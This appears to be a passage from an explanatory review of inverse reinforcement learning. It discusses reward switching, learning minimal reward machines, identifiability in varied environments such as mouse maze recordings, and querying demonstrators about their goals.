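With less data, more rewards are compatible with the estimated policy, so the algorithm can explain the policy with fewer switches. A long segment may therefore mean only that there was too little data to detect a change in reward. DIRL and HIQL used 200 trips through a maze with five times as many states, although they made stronger assumptions about the rewards. The algorithm requires all demonstrations to switch rewards at the same moments. The agent also plans with knowledge of future switches, which most switching models don't allow.

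In a second experiment, Shehab and colleagues assumed instead that the changing reward was a mixture of a few unknown maps, as in DIRL. They learned the reward in an open grid, then used it to predict behaviour after adding barriers. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, almost as good as the true reward's −1.250. Simply reusing the agent's old policy gave −1.285, which was better than the −1.355 from DIRL's reward. DIRL beat the old policy in another grid, where some cells tended to trap the agent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DIRL, which could not handle as many demonstrations.

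Preferring the simplest model can also remove something important. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, look for the reward machine with the fewest nodes that explains an agent's behaviour. For an agent that patrolled four rooms in order, only the true machine fitted, apart from different names for its nodes. But they also simulated a robot that had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted its behaviour, and the smallest had three nodes, while the true one had four. Once the robot had succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random in both cases, and its behaviour afterwards couldn't show which outcome had been the goal.

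Varied environments can test such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee good predictions in new ones, even if part of the reward remains unknown. The mouse recordings come close to such an experiment, but the mice that weren't thirsty also got no water in the maze, so thirst and the water supply changed together. Moving the port or blocking the usual route would better show whether a mouse wanted the water or had just learned a path.

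The experimenter can also ask the demonstrator for more information. In their 2026 work on reward machines, Shehab and colleagues choose which recorded trajectories the agent should continue, to see how it behaves after the most useful histories. This requires less data than collecting every possible history. If a person walked from A to B to C, asking them why they went to B would be quicker. Their answer may not be final, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.
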